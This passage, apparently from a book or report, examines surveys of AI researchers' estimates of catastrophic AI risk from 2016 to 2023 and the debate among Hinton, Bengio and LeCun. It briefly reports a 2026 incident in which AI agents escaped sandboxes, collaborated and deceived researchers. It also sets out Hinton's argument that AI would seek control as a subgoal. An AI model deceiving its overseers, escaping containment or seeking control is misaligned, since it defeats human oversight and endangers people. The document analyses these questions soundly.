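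The team asked respondents how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run, dividing their probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a median of 5% for "extremely bad". This estimate assumes that HLMI is built, so it is not the chance of a catastrophe by any particular date. It also can't be compared directly with the 8% from the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed, because that was a mean.

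Respondents were doubtful about an intelligence explosion. They gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at every task within two years of HLMI, and half thought the argument for an explosion was more likely wrong than right.

The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Of the respondents, 11% said it did not describe a real problem, 19% said the problem was real but unimportant, and 70% said it was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Most respondents therefore agreed with Russell that there was a problem, but were closer to Ng on whether to work on it yet.

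Even so, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. These answers are compatible, since such research can cover much more ordinary failures than the one Russell described.

The respondents were somewhat junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 for a sample of those who did not reply, and their work had fewer citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, which makes serious bias in the dates less likely. The team did not report the same check for the 5%. In a separate 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, AI experts put an even chance of HLMI at 2061 and roboticists at 2065, close to the machine-learning researchers' date, but that comparison also covers only timing.

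### The 2019 survey and the effect of new results

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated much of the survey with the 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Of these, 524 (20%) replied, most of them in September and October 2019. A technical fault had removed some questions, so the researchers collected corrected answers in March 2020. They also recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016.

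The new respondents considered a slightly easier milestone, machines able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They gave it a 50% chance by 2060. The 2016 figure, recalculated by the same method, was 2058. A total of 373 people, including some from the 2016 survey, answered about the long-run effects for humanity.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability, 2016 | Median probability, 2019 |
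|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction) | 5% | 2% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is the median answer for that outcome alone. The fall from 5% to 2% may not mean much, because most of the respondents were different and so was the milestone. When Zhang and colleagues scored the whole scale from good to bad, they found no significant change in the average. These results show no sign that researchers became more worried between 2016 and 2019.

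Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether people had changed their minds by matching 49 repeat respondents to their earlier forecasts of HLMI. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

This stability is surprising because AI had produced some striking results. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. According to CNA, an American research organisation, most AI experts had thought such a victory was 15 to 20 years away. The 2016 survey began two months after the match, so it did not measure what researchers believed before the match. Since AlphaGo had already won, AI Impacts asked when AI would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than a human plays, and the median answer was almost 18 years.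 Still, two-thirds of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while 10% said the opposite. The median career was six years, so the second half was roughly the period when deep learning was spreading through the field.

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecasts for particular achievements changed much more than their forecasts for human-level AI. They gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones. They now gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059, and expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition 29 years sooner. Based on the timing, Zhang and colleagues suggested that the new date for the bestseller might reflect progress with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They found no significant correlation between a person's forecasts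 for the milestones and that person's date for human-level AI.

Researchers did not consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of beating professional testers at every Atari game by late 2033, and in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark. But the respondents also expected about four of the survey's milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were.

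Nearly all of these answers were given before two further results appeared in 2020. In January researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as computing power, data and model size increase. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which was much larger than its predecessor and could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Both results were relevant to Ng's claim that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because they suggested that existing ones would keep improving with scale. The next large survey of AI researchers was in 2022, so GPT-3's effect on their opinions is difficult to separate from that of later models.

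### The gap between researchers and the safety community

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 replies.

In both questions, respondents estimated the chance that the future would have "drastically less" overall value than it could have had. The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical research on AI safety. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

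The 30% is fifteen times the 2% from AI researchers in 2019. Some of that difference comes from the wording. A future can be good and still be drastically worse than it might have been, and several respondents said they were unsure how to read the phrase. One who answered 50% thought a narrower reading would bring that figure down to about 15%. But Bensinger's figure was lower than it might have been because he did not ask people to assume that anyone would build human-level AI, and because he left out disasters in which AI does exactly what its users want.

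Bensinger also noted that people who knew his views might have felt some pressure to agree with them, and that people with strong views might have been more or less likely to reply. In another survey, from 2020, 75 people at a wider range of safety and governance organisations estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, this time including misuse. Their median was 10% and their mean was 23%. They chose from a list with far more options below 10% than above 90%, which may have pulled their answers down. Their median for the next 50 years alone was 5%.

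On these figures, the safety community's median was between five and fifteen times that of AI researchers before ChatGPT. Differences in wording could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The safety community had also thought more about the subject. Only 39% of the researchers in the 2016 survey had given a lot of thought to when human-level AI might arrive. But among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed later, those who had thought more were only slightly more concerned, if at all, so self-selection into safety work probably explains more of the gap than extra thought does.

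People in the safety community disagreed with each other, however. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the risk from too little safety research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who replied did so. For the risk from AI systems not doing what people intended, the median answer was 70% among the only five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, and 26% among those who named another employer. That gap of 44 percentage points was larger than the gap between the respondents who named another employer and the AI researchers of 2019.

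## 2022 and 2023: the same survey before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone talk to a language model, and then GPT-4, a more capable model. The questions were almost identical both times, so the two surveys work as a natural experiment, with one measurement before these releases and one after.

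The experiment has no control group, because every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT by October 2023. During the same fourteen months, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, said publicly that they had become worried, two open letters on AI safety drew wide publicity, and governments began work on regulation. The surveys can show how much opinion changed, but they cannot separate the effect of the new models from that of everything said about them.

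### The two samples

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at those two conferences, at three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That survey ran from 5 to 24 October, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those contacted at working email addresses.

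As in 2016, each person saw only some of the questions, so a particular question can have far fewer answers than the survey had participants. Grace and colleagues report that 73% of participants reached the end of the survey in 2022 and 95% did in 2023.

### Earlier dates

Each respondent gave three estimates of when HLMI would arrive, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in the little more than a year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

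Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a shift that large. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the average predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years, excluding the most extreme answers, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. Even among 2023 respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the predicted wait was 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

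The expected date for machines outdoing people at every occupation, rather than every task, came forward even more, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date came forward by an average of one year, and for 11 tasks it moved later. The change was smaller partly because a task that people expect in five years cannot come forward by thirteen. The pattern between 2016 and 2019 was nearly the reverse.

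In some respects, the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected slower progress than those surveyed in 2016. They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, while the 2016 respondents had given it the same chance by 2025. They also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016. By the summer of 2022, researchers had known about GPT-3 for two years, and their central date for HLMI had barely moved. So either researchers found GPT-4 much more persuasive than its predecessors, or using a chatbot, and watching everyone else use one, changed their minds in a way that published results had not.

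### A median that stayed at 5%

Every respondent who finished the survey answered two questions about catastrophe. The first repeated the 2016 question about the long-run effects of HLMI, in which the worst of the five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person saw one version of the second question. The basic version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. Another version asked the same about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" instead of AI advances in general. A third, new in 2023, was the basic version with "within the next 100 years" at the end. The table combines results from the journal article and the earlier preprint by Grace and colleagues.

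| Question | Answers, 2022 and 2023 | Median, 2022 and 2023 | Mean, 2022 and 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 559 and 2,704 | 5% and 5% | 14% and 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 and 1,321 | 5% and 5% | 15.7% and 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 and 661 | 10% and 10% | 20.5% and 19.4% | 51% |
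| The same as the second row, within 100 years | not asked and 655 | not asked and 5% | not asked and 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts got a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but Zhang and colleagues got 2% in 2019 from a nearly identical question.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so an answer of 5% did not necessarily mean that a researcher was pessimistic overall.

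The median was the same in both years, but on this question researchers as a group looked less worried after ChatGPT than before it. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If that share had reached 50%, the median would have been 10%, double the 2016 figure. By 2023 the share had fallen to 38%, and the mean had fallen by about a third.

That fall may not be real, because only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question, compared with nearly everyone in 2023. If those who didn't answer were less interested in AI risk than those who did, the 2022 figure was too high. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. AI Impacts cites a high completion rate as evidence against this kind of bias, but that rate applies only to 2023.

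The questions on extinction and disempowerment show no clear change. The surveys rule out a dramatic increase in concern but not a modest one, because so few people answered these questions in 2022. The mean for the basic version rose by half a percentage point, but with only 149 answers in the first year, a true rise of about four points or a fall of about three would also fit the data.

### Why the dates moved and the risk did not

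The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, even though they came to expect superhuman machines 13 years sooner. Joshua Blake, commenting on a forum post about the results, Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, guessed that many people had typed 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". The distribution gives this some support. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5% and 38% gave it at least 10%, so about a fifth of all answers fell between 5% and just under 10%. With that many answers in this range, opinion could shift quite far in either direction before the median left it.

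Rounding can explain why the median keeps coming out at exactly 5%. It explains less well why the averages, which reflect the size of every answer, also didn't rise. If people had become more worried, many would have answered 10% or 20% instead of 5%, and the mean would have gone up.

Alternatively, the four venues added in 2023 may have brought in less worried people, whose answers cancelled out a rise in concern among NeurIPS and ICML authors. Grace and colleagues published a comparison of the old and new venues only for forecast dates. The two groups' HLMI forecasts differed by about three months, so the wider sample cannot have caused the 13-year shift.

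The paper gives no such breakdown for the risk questions. But suppose that authors from the original conferences had raised their average answer to the basic extinction question from 15.7% to 20%. The overall average would then be 16.2% only if authors from the new venues averaged about 11%, little more than half as much. A gap that large would be surprising between people who publish in overlapping fields and often at the same conferences.

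The most convincing explanation is that beliefs about when HLMI will arrive are separate from beliefs about how dangerous it will be, and the questions treat them separately. Respondents to the first question are told to assume that HLMI will exist, so the question doesn't depend on when it arrives. The basic extinction question has no deadline either. Someone who thought in 2022 that HLMI was almost certain to arrive eventually and carried a 5% risk could move the date 13 years earlier and still give 5%. Even answers to the version with a deadline would hardly change, because 2047 and 2060 both fall well within 100 years.

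An earlier date should raise the estimate only for people who think safety depends on having enough time to prepare. Russell took this view when he compared AI to an approaching asteroid, but most respondents do not seem to have held it strongly. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. If most had seen speed itself as the danger, many more would have chosen slower progress. That may have changed by 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though the question was about policy rather than optimism.

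Researchers' expectations about what would happen after HLMI were also stable. The median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was 10%, as in 2016, and the median respondent still rated the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely to be right as wrong. If ChatGPT had persuaded researchers that a sudden loss of control was more likely, these answers would probably have changed too.

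Some of the researchers' attitudes changed over the series, but mostly before ChatGPT, and their opinions on danger changed little during the period of greatest public alarm. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, but only to 70% in 2023. In 2022, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, as did 55% in 2023.

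### The language researchers

Another survey from 2022 shows how much results depend on whether respondents are asked for a number. Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. Grace and colleagues report that 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, or about 5%. Respondents said whether they found it "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems could lead, before the century ends, to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who answered, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

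Agreeing that a catastrophe is "plausible" doesn't commit anyone to a particular probability. One person may call a 1% chance plausible, while another may reserve the word for something that could easily happen. The statement also attributes the disaster to decisions made by AI systems, so someone who mainly fears terrorists using AI to design a virus could reasonably disagree with it. The threshold is also lower than extinction, since an all-out nuclear war might leave most of humanity alive.

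Despite that lower threshold, 64% of the language researchers did not call such a catastrophe plausible, while 58% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Differences between the two fields and the deadline of 2100 may explain some of this gap, but the question format probably matters too. People who find the idea far-fetched can simply disagree with a statement, whereas they may write a small positive number when asked for a percentage. The survey is therefore some evidence that an answer of 5% can reflect a weaker belief than it appears to. It also supports AI Impacts' broader point, since more than a third of the language researchers accepted that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war.

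### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

AI Impacts released its 2023 results in January 2024, and headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several AI researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Tom Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had served on the association's 2008–09 panel on the future of AI. Dietterich was invited to take part in the survey but declined after reading the questions. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

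He was right that the first catastrophe question assumes HLMI, but the others don't, so someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer them with 0%. Those questions still had medians of 5% or 10%, and their means were higher than the first question's.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. One version of the question did name a general cause, human inability to control AI, and respondents gave it the highest estimates. A more specific question might therefore have made the results look more alarming.

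In a long reply to the survey's critics, published in October 2025, Grace disputed the idea that the survey was mainly about extinction. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents rated everyday risks from AI, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents also took those risks more seriously than extinction. In 2023, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh of the eleven scenarios for extreme concern.

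This answers the complaint that AI Impacts ignored present harms, but Dietterich had a deeper objection. He doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and he wanted funding for research that would assess each risk properly. Grace largely accepts his premise. She wrote that there was little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and that they should prompt more dedicated analysis. She defends asking anyway because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Her defence supports using the 5% as a report of what researchers say they believe, but not as a measurement of the danger, which is roughly how the headlines used it.

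Some critics also saw a conflict of interest, because AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. Grace replied that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. She added that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias deliberately. Readers can check the work themselves, because AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and has published the questions and the anonymised answers.

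### The researchers who did not reply

Dietterich's refusal is also an example of non-response bias, since he declined because of his opinion of the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she seldom answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that this could skew the sample towards junior people. It did somewhat, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% for all respondents. Researchers with more than 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, at 48%.

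Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding them would have changed the population as well as the sample, because many people who publish at them study law, philosophy or social science.

A commenter called "lilly" made the most detailed case against the survey in the discussion under Grace's post. The commenter said that leading medical journals often refuse to publish surveys with response rates below 60%, and argued that researchers who think AI risk is silly would be especially likely to ignore this one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by calculating how much this bias could change the results. About 40% of respondents had given a probability of at least 10%. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano found a threefold difference implausible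 given that the invitation had not mentioned risk. The largest differences AI Impacts had measured between groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5 to one. A bias of that size in either direction would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

Grace reported in her 2025 reply that about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so she concludes that few can have left because of it. But there were 492 such people in 2023, enough that their answers could have changed the median. In the worst case, if all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share at 5% or above would drop from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Many researchers would still have given a substantial probability.

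The remaining bias is hard to measure. Higher payments may not reveal it. Grace said in the earlier discussion that she had already tried offering $100 in 2022, and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The bias may also run in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

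In one table in the journal article, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% figure deserves particular caution because, if right, it would help the critics by suggesting that a committed minority was pulling the results up. But it is very hard to reconcile with another table in the article, which gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more. On the separate extinction questions, the medians were 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

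Non-response bias matters less when comparing 2022 with 2023, because a bias that is the same in both years cancels out. The bias might have grown, since AI risk was constantly in the news by late 2023 and worried researchers may have become keener to take part. But a larger bias should have raised respondents' risk estimates, and the estimates did not go up.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. The published series therefore ends in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It cannot show whether researchers kept to the sooner dates they forecast in 2023, or whether their estimates of the danger later rose.

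## 2023: prominent researchers change position, and others object

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, but during the same months two of the field's most eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said they had changed their minds. By the summer of 2023 both were warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, dismissed the idea. All three understood the technology about as well as anyone alive, so ignorance cannot explain their disagreement.

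### Hinton and the advantage of digital machines

Hinton announced in early May 2023, at 75, that he was leaving Google. He left partly because of his age, but also because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). He now tentatively estimated 5 to 20 years. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*).

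His technical reason is that digital models can share knowledge more easily than brains can. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) notes that a digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so the same model can run on any number of machines. What a brain learns depends on the physical details of that particular brain and is lost when it dies. A teacher can pass on knowledge only by getting a pupil to imitate the results, which is slow.

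Digital copies can share what they learn more quickly. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. A thousand identical copies can each train on different data and compute how their weights should change. Applying the average of those changes to every copy gives each one a share of what all the others learned. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton told a conference that May. He thought this was why a chatbot such as GPT-4 could learn thousands of times more than any one person, even though it has far fewer connections than a brain.

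By 2023, engineers had been training networks on many processors at once for years, and Hinton had helped develop the underlying learning method in the 1980s. The new evidence was how well the trained networks worked. In 2015, Andrew Ng had used a similar fact about translation systems to argue the opposite. Hinton's argument is strong on how much a machine can come to know, but weaker on Ng's complaint that machines learn less than people do from each example.

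Hinton's case for danger relied on Omohundro's point that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, since knowledge alone does not make a machine dangerous. He expected a system that could set its own subgoals to realise "that getting more control is a very good subgoal". In September 2026 he gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would see that the request was meant to give people a better world. Hinton therefore does not expect a superintelligence to misread its instructions as crudely as the machine in Bostrom's Riemann example. He fears that it would take control because that is often the easiest way to get things done.

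When CBS News asked Geoffrey Hinton in March 2023 about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that by June 2026 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He has also become more specific about remedies. In 2023 he said that he had no simple solution, and that stopping development might be rational but it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. After a briefing for US senators in September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, and said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Two months later, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns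 an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow down. He told her there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate mankind.

### Bengio's account of his own resistance

In August 2023 Bengio explained his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI and understanding the argument intellectually, but not taking in what it meant for his own career. At the time, he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, so safety measures would be difficult to design in advance. This was close to Ng's position. Bengio was glad that other people studied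 safety, and carried on with his research.

When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language but still lacked "system 2" abilities (slow, deliberate reasoning), and he had written papers on the missing ingredients. Then GPT-4 proved clearly better at reasoning, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. This was evidence against his published view. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that might close the rest of the gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

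Bengio also drew on Hinton, who had argued in a talk at Cambridge that machines with the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because computers calculate exactly and communicate so fast. Bengio put the speed of human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading out a network's 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 1,300 years. A fast data-centre link can send them in a few seconds. The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since a sentence can express an idea much more compactly than a list of weights, but the gap would still be huge if it were thousands of times smaller.

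Much of Bengio's essay explains why he had not worried earlier. He had built his career and identity on the belief that his work was good for humanity, and the thought that the work might be destructive was painful. "Human nature will lead us towards brushing aside these thoughts," he wrote, or towards reassuring arguments. He often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild, and some days he wished he could feel as he had before 2023. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

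This explains how a researcher could resist the argument for years, but it does not make the argument correct. Bengio acknowledged that his own thinking was probably biased too, and wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He also distinguished scientific caution from practical caution, a difference that can lead people who agree on a probability to disagree about whether to raise the alarm. His example was from 1939, when Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative thing was to play this down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

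Bengio has since moved his research towards the risks of advanced AI, according to Nature's *It keeps me awake at night*. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for governments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him, so his position does not depend on thinking that catastrophe is likely.

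### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Bengio had already signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to agree on safety rules. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". According to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, over 1,100 notable people had signed by the time the letter attracted publicity, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

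It is unclear how many people signed. Brown reported more than 27,000 signatures in May 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 at about the same time, but the institute's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Anyone could add a name through an online form, and several people on the early list had never signed, according to TechYes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*.

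Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37, and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, and they worried about misinformation, lost jobs, and a few companies gaining too much power. James Koppel, by contrast, thought that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build such systems. The sample was small and self-selected, so the proportions may be off, but it shows that many people signed without believing that extinction was likely.

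On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence text that left less room for this kind of disagreement. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, whose AAAI panel had been sceptical of such fears fourteen years earlier, also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that it verified signatories by email or personal contact and that Meta's leaders had not signed.

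The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. The statement is good evidence that eminent researchers were now willing to sign a warning that used the word "extinction", which the 2015 letter had avoided. It does not show when they began to take the risk seriously, or how likely they thought extinction was. Horvitz may have become more worried since 2009, or he may have thought all along that even a small chance deserved attention. The signatures show only that the signatories considered extinction one of the world's most important problems, though the press release said they were "establishing" it as one. Because the statement proposed no specific action, company heads could sign it and carry on building, whereas following the pause letter would have meant stopping their largest training runs for six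 months.

### LeCun's case against the fear

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea that intelligence leads to the pursuit of power. He argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, and that this drive has little to do with intelligence, since the cleverest people are often not the ones who seek power. He argued that a machine would want to dominate only if somebody built that desire into it, and that designers could give it safe objectives instead.

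The strongest reply to LeCun is Omohundro's argument about subgoals, which does not depend on a machine wanting power for its own sake. LeCun's point about evolution therefore does not rebut it, though it is a good answer to films in which machines come to hate their makers. His suggestion that designers can choose safe objectives does address Omohundro's argument, provided that designers know how to do it, and Bengio had concluded in 2023 that nobody did.

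In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the two sides drew different lessons from the incident. Hinton pointed out that agents told to exploit a software flaw had worked out how to collaborate and had deceived human researchers about what they did. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the supposedly closed environments in which agents run (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A leaky sandbox can explain how the agents got out, but not why they hid what they were doing. But hiding something during an assigned task is very different from trying to take over the world.

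LeCun also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI, because systems that rely on what they learned in training do not understand the real world well enough. He has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build systems that can predict what will happen next in their surroundings. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* for the Korean news site iNews24, reported that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at an event in Seoul in October 2026. LeCun said that present systems mostly reproduce existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He expected AI to improve gradually in many separate fields, so that no all-powerful system could suddenly appear, and said that with proper safety standards developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

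Mathematics and software are large exceptions, because people use both to build AI. A language model that is good at them might help design the systems LeCun says are needed. If he is right about language models, that affects when human-level AI arrives and how it works, but not necessarily whether it is dangerous. His argument that progress will be gradual is more relevant to the risk, because gradual progress would give people a chance to notice mistakes, as Karnofsky argued in 2011.

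The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized Hinton on different grounds in 2026. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus wrote that researchers who build language models are "creating interactive fiction", not new beings. A program that takes control to finish a task is dangerous whether or not it experiences anything, so Hinton being wrong about this would not remove much of the urgency, although Lichtenberg suggested it would.

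### The harms already happening

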